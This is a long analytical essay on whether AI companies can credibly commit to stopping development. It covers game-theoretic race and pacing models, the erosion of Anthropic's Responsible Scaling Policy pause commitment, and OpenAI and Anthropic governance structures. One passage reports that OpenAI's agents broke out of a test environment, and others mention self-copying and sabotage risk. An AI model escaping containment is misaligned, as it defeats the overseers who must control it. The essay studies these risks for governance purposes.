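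Detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can make the outcome worse, while detecting it much faster can make the outcome better. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. With a shorter lag, each firm is tempted to race past the date and stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, because it won't have to wait long to find out. The agreement then fails, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the lag falls below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will respond so soon.

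This harm occurs only in joint stops between firms that deeply distrust each other. In the example, it does not occur once the chance that the rival is rational exceeds about 12%. For a founder who leaves alone, faster news only helps. But if the chance that the rival is rational is below about 5%, nobody stops first, even when news is instant.

### Slowing down without leaving

These results depend heavily on stopping being irreversible. If a firm could restart, its rivals might not take its stop as final, and the ceiling would no longer hold. But the threat of restarting can also deter a rival from cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written soon after Amodei's September essay, examines this case in a model of pacing.

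Each firm can now choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level there is danger, which may grow with the gap. The danger persists during a pause until safety catches up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it ends when development stops.

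| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | Rate at which its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate | 3 |
| *g* | Speed at which safety advances | 1/2 |
| λ_eff | Effective hazard: the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual hazard | 0.9 |

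The two most important strategies are racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the safety threshold both advance at the speed *g*, so neither creates any risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait.

The effective hazard determines which strategies can be equilibria. Slowing from full speed to *g* costs a firm α(1 − *g*) in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it recovers β(1 − *g*), because its rival's progress was eating into its profits. The net cost of slowing together is therefore (α − β)(1 − *g*), or 0.5 in the example, and the cost of slowing alone is α(1 − *g*), or 1.0. These are the two cutoffs:

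- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races.

At 0.9, the example falls in the middle range. Suppose one firm sits exactly on the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it slows to half speed while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what happens next:

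| Course of play | Leader's payoff per unit of initial profit |
|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows until its rival draws level, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader slows until its rival draws level, then both pace | 0.3699 |

A leader that slows first loses slightly if its rival races anyway, and gains more than that if the rival slows too. It therefore does not need to be sure that the rival will follow. On these figures, slowing first is worthwhile if the chance of that is above about 17%.

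Only the leader can make the industry safer by slowing down, since the most advanced system determines the hazard. If safety advances half as fast as capabilities, a company with a three-month lead could hold the frontier at a safe level for six months before its rival caught up. A second-place company can't do this, and slowing down may even do harm, because the leader will be less willing to wait for a rival that takes longer to catch up. This gives some support to the case for having a careful company in front, provided that it uses its lead to slow down.

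Faster safety progress also helps, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If the hazard were 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and *g* rose from 1/2 to 3/5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Restraint can also depend on the threat of punishment. Under a grim trigger strategy, both firms hold back as long as neither departs from the plan, and race forever if either does. A firm that has left for good can't carry out that threat. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain that preserves the threat, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a trailing competitor that agrees not to pursue a technology. The competitor can resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found that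 voluntary pledges led to safer development in a simulated race when developers who broke them were punished.

### How long a secret can last

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may see progress only when a product appears. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by adding a deployment lag *L* to the pacing model. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing in response.

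Pacing survives only if this head start is worth less than continued cooperation. For hazards between the two cutoffs, there is a longest lag, *L*\*, at which the value of cheating exactly equals the value of pacing. The result requires a hazard that cannot rise without limit, so take one that is constant above the safety threshold and keep the other numbers from the example:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
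|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any length |

The tolerable lag falls sharply as the danger becomes less severe. At a hazard of 0.6, firms have to learn of each other's progress about seven times as fast as at 0.9. The units of time are arbitrary, so the lags are not estimates in months.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag because they would see a model before its release. Anthropic's unilateral commitment to accept them lets competitors check on Anthropic but doesn't reveal what those competitors are doing. Competitors remain tempted to cheat until they accept evaluators too.

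The finding seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are and cannot respond to one another's restraint. An evaluator's confirmation that a company is keeping to its pace supports a slowdown, whereas publishing how closely the company trails the leader could tempt the leader to cut corners if its lead is narrow.

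The deployment model also assumes that only released models are dangerous. This fits AI poorly, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret endangers itself and everyone else from the start, so a firm that understood the risk would be less tempted to cheat.

### Two governments

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask a similar question about two states that could each impose a moratorium on superintelligence. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% risk of losing control of the system. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win. The main variable is *C*, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely.

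In a winner-take-all contest between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, each state races whatever the other does if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, the outcome that opponents of a unilateral stop fear.

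Both states choose once, so neither can set an example for the other. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not whether any government's estimate has passed 1.6. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

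### More firms, and less agreement

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. The backward-induction proof extends to more firms, but trust becomes harder to sustain as the number grows. The danger remains if even one rival never stops. If a founder has four rivals and each would follow with an independent probability of 80%, all four follow only 41% of the time.

An exit also leaves fewer competitors, which may itself reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. By the same reasoning, an exit could make the industry somewhat more careful even if rivals took over all the departing company's chips and staff. In the model, firms in a large enough market also race even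 though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

The assumption that firms agree about the danger is less realistic. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, if one firm stops at the ceiling of 3.5 but its rival believes the hazard is half as high, the rival continues to about 4.4. Leaders of AI companies disagree about the danger by far more than a factor of two, and a rival that sees almost no danger will behave much like one that never stops. An exit could do more by changing the rival's mind about the danger than by removing a competitor.

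A rival's decision to stop also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. If models already in use posed a permanent risk, stopping would only keep that risk from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would then never stop because of a severe but steady hazard, since it would face the same hazard either way. They also suggest that if a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, its exit could embolden the remaining firms by making racing safer for them.

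### A founder who counts other people's losses

The firms in these models fear disaster only because it would end their profits, whereas a safety-motivated founder presumably also cares about the harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses.

The effect can be large. Against a rival that always races, the leader in the earlier example earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing. Slowing down for 0.2 units of time cuts the discounted probability of disaster from about 20% to 11%. A founder who valued the harm to others at even a sixth of the company's own value would therefore slow down, even without expecting the rival to do the same. Since the harm may include human extinction, almost any concern for other people would be enough to make the founder slow down.

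The same concern would make a founder leave earlier. In the market-share example, a founder who weighed the harm to others as heavily as the loss of the company would want to stop at a level of about 1.7, while a profit-seeking firm would continue to 3.5. If both firms shared this concern, the ceiling would fall to 1.7. If only the founder had it and left at that point, the rival would stop at about 2.7, so the race would end sooner but with the less worried company ahead.

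A founder's known concern about safety can also be a disadvantage. In a war of attrition, a firm has reason to hold out if it expects its opponent to give in first, and rivals are most likely to expect this of the founder who talks most about catastrophe. Restraint that depends on a threat to resume racing is also weaker, because rivals may doubt that such a founder would carry out the threat.

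## Why a promise to stop later is hard to keep

Rivals also have to judge whether a founder who promises to stop will still want to stop when the time comes. In the two-stage example, the founder promised sincerely but then did better by continuing. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that governments have the same problem, even when they mean well and never change their goals.

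One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes worthwhile, and the government builds the dams. People who foresee this ignore the announcement.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the problem comes from. Write *S*(*x*, *a*) for how well things turn out for the promiser, where *x* is what other people do now and *a* is what the promiser does later, such as how long it pauses. Other people act on what they expect, so *x* depends on *a*. The best plan, seen from the start, satisfies

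∂*S*/∂*a* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*a*) = 0.

When the time comes to keep the promise, other people have already acted and *x* is fixed, so the promiser chooses *a* to satisfy ∂*S*/∂*a* = 0. This condition no longer includes the term for the value of being believed. The original plan is still the best one only if that term was zero, either because nobody reacted to the promise or because their reactions made no difference. For an AI company, the reactions might include researchers taking jobs, critics softening and legislators waiting. By the time the danger sign appears, the company already has those benefits, whether or not it then stops.

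In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, another economist, looked for ways to make such promises credible. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim make himself vulnerable by confessing to something shameful, or by doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then retaliate if the victim broke his promise, which would give him a reason to believe it and let the victim go.

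In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster uses Homer's story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. For Elster, people bind themselves only when they set up some process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. A company that publishes a safety policy sets up such a process, because breaking the policy would be embarrassing. But if the company can also rewrite the policy, it can release itself, much as Ulysses could have if his crew had still taken his orders.

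Sometimes a promiser changes plans because they have learned that the original plan was bad, which is not time inconsistency. Outsiders can hardly tell the two apart, since a company that wants to escape a promise can nearly always point to something it has learned.

### The promise of 2023

The best-documented promise to stop AI development is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of danger with the safeguards it requires. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with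 the safeguards for the relevant level.

Anthropic's procedure was to test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (training computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests would give warning while effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model reached the danger point. If a model triggered the warning and the next safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, it would resume training only once the safeguards for containing the model were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

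Anthropic also anticipated two pressures that would later count against the promise. It committed to managing its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. It also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

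Anthropic publicized its promise to pause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies. The company said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

### How the promise wore down

A pause becomes more expensive as a company grows, and having more money does not always make it easier to afford. Suppose a young company has $1 billion in the bank and owes $20 million a month for chips. With no revenue, it could last 50 months. If a few years later it has $50 billion but owes $10 billion a month, it could last only five months. A real company would keep some revenue during a pause, but large computing contracts like Anthropic's still shorten the time it could last. Staff who own shares also have more to lose as the shares rise in value.

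Anthropic also weakened its promise about its finances over the same period. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, the company promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Version 3.0 contains no financial provision for a pause.

The company also decides whether the danger sign has appeared. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold, and they settled any ambiguity in the text. But if they could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, they had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule that month, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its models needed them.

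But when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that it had introduced those safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. As GovAI notes, the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

A decision in February 2026 shows how much could depend on judgment. A model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do everything that a junior researcher working remotely for the company does. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", according to the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the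 policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold. The determination may have been correct, and the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, but outsiders had no way to check the determination before the threshold changed.

Thresholds that had seemed precise became vague as models approached them. In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before the slower laboratory trials finished. The company had put off writing thresholds for later levels. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

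The threshold for automated AI research shows the difficulty best. Anthropic used four definitions of it in 21 months:

| Date | What would count as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or one year brings two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 average (about a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute) |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
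| April 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in overall capabilities doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| July 2026 | As in April, but a speed-up from AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Suppose progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its old pace. On one reading of the April text, the threshold has been crossed because AI has doubled the rate of progress. Under the July text, it has not. Anthropic reasonably explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a rival or regulator who had relied on an earlier definition would have been watching for the wrong event.

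Anthropic could make all these changes because the policy allows amendments that the board approves after consulting a separate oversight trust. In 2023 the company expected most amendments to be incremental, and many were, but some relaxed rules it had just failed to meet. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the requirement that tests establish the sixfold safety margin, which its tests in one area had not been designed to do. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems right. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic made such changes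 because it had learned something or because the old rules were inconvenient.

The policy's treatment of rivals changed the most. A footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the argument that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The exception had begun as an emergency measure against something like a rogue state, but version 2.0 let an ordinary competitor trigger it. In 2026 it became the basis of the whole policy.

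| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | When the next level's safeguards are not ready | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When neither the safeguards nor equivalent interim measures are ready; it would also pause training of comparable or stronger models until security met the standard | A careless rival at or near a threshold may justify lower safeguards |
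| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it has a clear lead, or when all close competitors are demonstrably safe and it is not | Decides whether there is any duty to delay |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0; in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. It also dropped its commitments to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable and to make an affirmative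 case for safety once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals. The company grades itself on them in public but says they are not "hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. Unlike most earlier reporting, the report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's board and the trust must approve if its justification for going ahead is largely that rivals pose the same danger anyway.

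An appendix contains what remains of the promise to stop. It sets out three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
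- **Every close competitor is safe.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

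The case most people worry about falls between the first two situations. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race if even one serious competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful a competitor is. Under version 2.2, by contrast, doubt about a model's danger counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only the leader can make the industry safer by slowing down. Anthropic's commitment to do roughly that if it is the clear leader therefore still has some value. But the commitment also gives Anthropic a reason to conclude that its lead is small, because the obligation ends if Anthropic believes this.

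None of the four updates from April to July 2026 restored the commitment to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic acknowledged that it had always been free to pause, so the addition showed outsiders its attitude but did not bind it. Version 3.2 gave the oversight trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

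### The company's reasons

Besides the argument that careless developers would set the pace, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous thresholds had made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. For the last reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

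GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then changed their minds. They saw three options for the company. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer more transparency instead, which they thought was the best option.

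Williams and Freund still see substantial drawbacks to dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer means breaking a famous promise. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that people would react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic judges the danger too high but justifies release anyway. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may weaken them without adding any transparency. Anthropic could have given up less by committing to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, which it could maintain whatever its rivals did. And if the problem is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

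### Was it a broken promise?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects complaints from people who say Anthropic's staff told them the policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. He now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but many people understood them differently.

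Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, says the stronger impression helped Anthropic dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, such reactions make a promise valuable before it has to be kept.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts part of this. He says the company's text and many employees, himself included, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy reflects, and that this showed poor judgment. He agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thinks talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier mattered more. He disagrees about regulation, because he saw the policy as a trial of rules that governments might later adopt. Nobody has measured how many people took a job or dropped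 an objection because of the promise.

Thomas also says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. The company then issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, which kept the commitment to pause. Those discussions were not a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But for a year employees could see that the promise might be dropped, while the outsiders relying on it could not.

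GovAI offers one defence, that the promise had been conditional since 2024, when the footnote about careless rivals appeared. It adds that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was firm. The defence is limited because Anthropic did not use the footnote. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the footnote's condition had not been met, and it used its general power to amend the policy instead.

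Another defence is that Anthropic learned something. The ambiguity of the thresholds seems to have surprised it, and it had hoped for more from governments. But it says it recognised from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It also anticipated competition, which the 2023 footnote had ruled out as an excuse. Anthropic promised to stop despite foreseeing that these two problems would tempt it to continue, and later concluded that stopping would be a mistake.

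The rewrite was both a permitted amendment and a broken promise. Anthropic followed its own procedure and explained the change publicly. But it had told a government and many individuals that it would pause under stated conditions, and it withdrew that promise when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. Anthropic's right to amend the policy protects it from the charge of violating it, but doesn't settle what the company owed to people who had relied on its assurances.

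Even the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the policy just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old version unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz agrees, and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. The only penalty for breaking the policy had ever been anger at the company, which was too small to prevent the change. Mowshowitz now advises people to read Anthropic's "commitments" as intentions. He is more hopeful that a lab will take a stand when the moment comes than that it will keep an earlier promise to do so. Anthropic's delays in autumn 2026, after it had dropped the commitment, give that view some support.

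### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

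These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which a rival could trigger merely by getting close to a threshold. But a company can satisfy the last condition by keeping its safeguards slightly better than the worst company's. Suppose two companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 2. If both careful companies had OpenAI's clause, each could argue that the harm is already possible and that its own model adds little risk, and both could end up just above 2. The argument may be sound for a single company and a single kind of misuse. But when several companies use it at once, the small risks they add can amount to a large one, especially if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system.

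In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that some of them do little good unless everyone adopts them. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. Anthropic moved towards this position when it rewrote its own safety policy a year later, though it set out in more detail what it would do alone.

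The companies' policies differ most importantly in what each company does when it knows little about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Under Anthropic's current policy, the stronger duties begin only when the company has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't make clear what it would do. Companies usually know little about their rivals' unreleased models, so these defaults will often determine how they act.

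Conditional clauses could still help companies slow down together. If each company would accept stronger safeguards once the others had them, all of them could adopt them together. That would require the companies to state matching conditions and verify one another's safeguards. At present, each company has written its own conditions and decides for itself whether its rivals have met them.

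## Charters, trusts and boards that could force a stop

A company that sets its own conditions for stopping and judges whether they have been met can keep deciding that they haven't. A founder who wants others to believe a promise to stop has to give some of that power away. AI founders have tried to do this with charters, nonprofit boards, trusts and special classes of shares. The strength of such an arrangement depends on who can trigger it, who can amend it, who gains from waiving it, and whether an outsider can enforce it. It is weak if the people who would gain from waiving it can also amend it, or if they alone decide when it applies.

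### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and help it, but only if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would build artificial general intelligence within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

Only OpenAI could trigger the clause, because it would judge both the rival's values and the rival's progress. The rival had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not demand help. OpenAI could also amend the charter, and its staff and investors would gain if it did. OpenAI wrote in the same charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a good influence, and a company that believes this has a reason not to step aside and will be slow to decide that a competitor deserves to win.

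OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, described the clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The structure also capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could never get more than $1 billion. Once the company was valuable enough to pay that, further growth would earn the investor nothing, and a stop would cost them less. The idea was sound, but a cap that high would take effect only after enormous success.

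OpenAI has since given up both. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and it left the promise to step aside out of the principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It had never acted on that promise. It had also shortened its mission statement, which it changed six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version no longer mentioned safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

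### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, a much stronger power than the charter clause, and it owed its duty to the mission, not investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

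On paper, this board did well on the four questions. A majority of directors could act without anyone's permission, investors could not change the rules, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had no financial stake in the company. No court or regulator overruled them. But the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had money, chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they would probably have kept control of a nearly empty company while its former staff continued their work at Microsoft. According to the staff letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of the mission, but it would not have slowed AI development much to destroy the company.

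Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, led to the dismissal. Employees might have reacted differently to a board that had evidence of danger. Even so, any board that tries to stop a lab can control the company's legal decisions but not where its researchers work next.

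### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

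The committee improves on the charter clause because people other than the chief executive can trigger it and a state official can hold OpenAI to the agreement. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. But the power Stokel-Walker describes covers releases, not training. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough.

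The foundation would also lose a great deal from a stop, because its stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, pays for its charitable work. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she says that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

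Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose, arguing that Altman and others had broken a promise to run it as a charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and the court scheduled the trial for spring 2026. OpenAI completed the restructuring before the trial, so a verdict could at most unwind an arrangement that investors had already paid for. Musk's motives were also easy to attack because he owned a competing AI company, and other outsiders who can afford such a lawsuit will often be competitors too.

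The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more. They supervise charities, so they did not have to prove that anyone had promised them anything. They could set conditions because they acted before OpenAI restructured, when it wanted their consent.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic divided control among several groups. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

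| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and others who hold ordinary shares | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
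| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust is the mechanism that could force a stop. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests against stockholders'. They choose four of the seven directors, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trustees cannot order a stop themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to find directors willing to order a stop, and those directors might have to replace the chief executive to carry it out. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to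 release a dangerous model.

A single vacancy can leave a trust without a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but until it did, it could not outvote Amodei, whom it might need to overrule.

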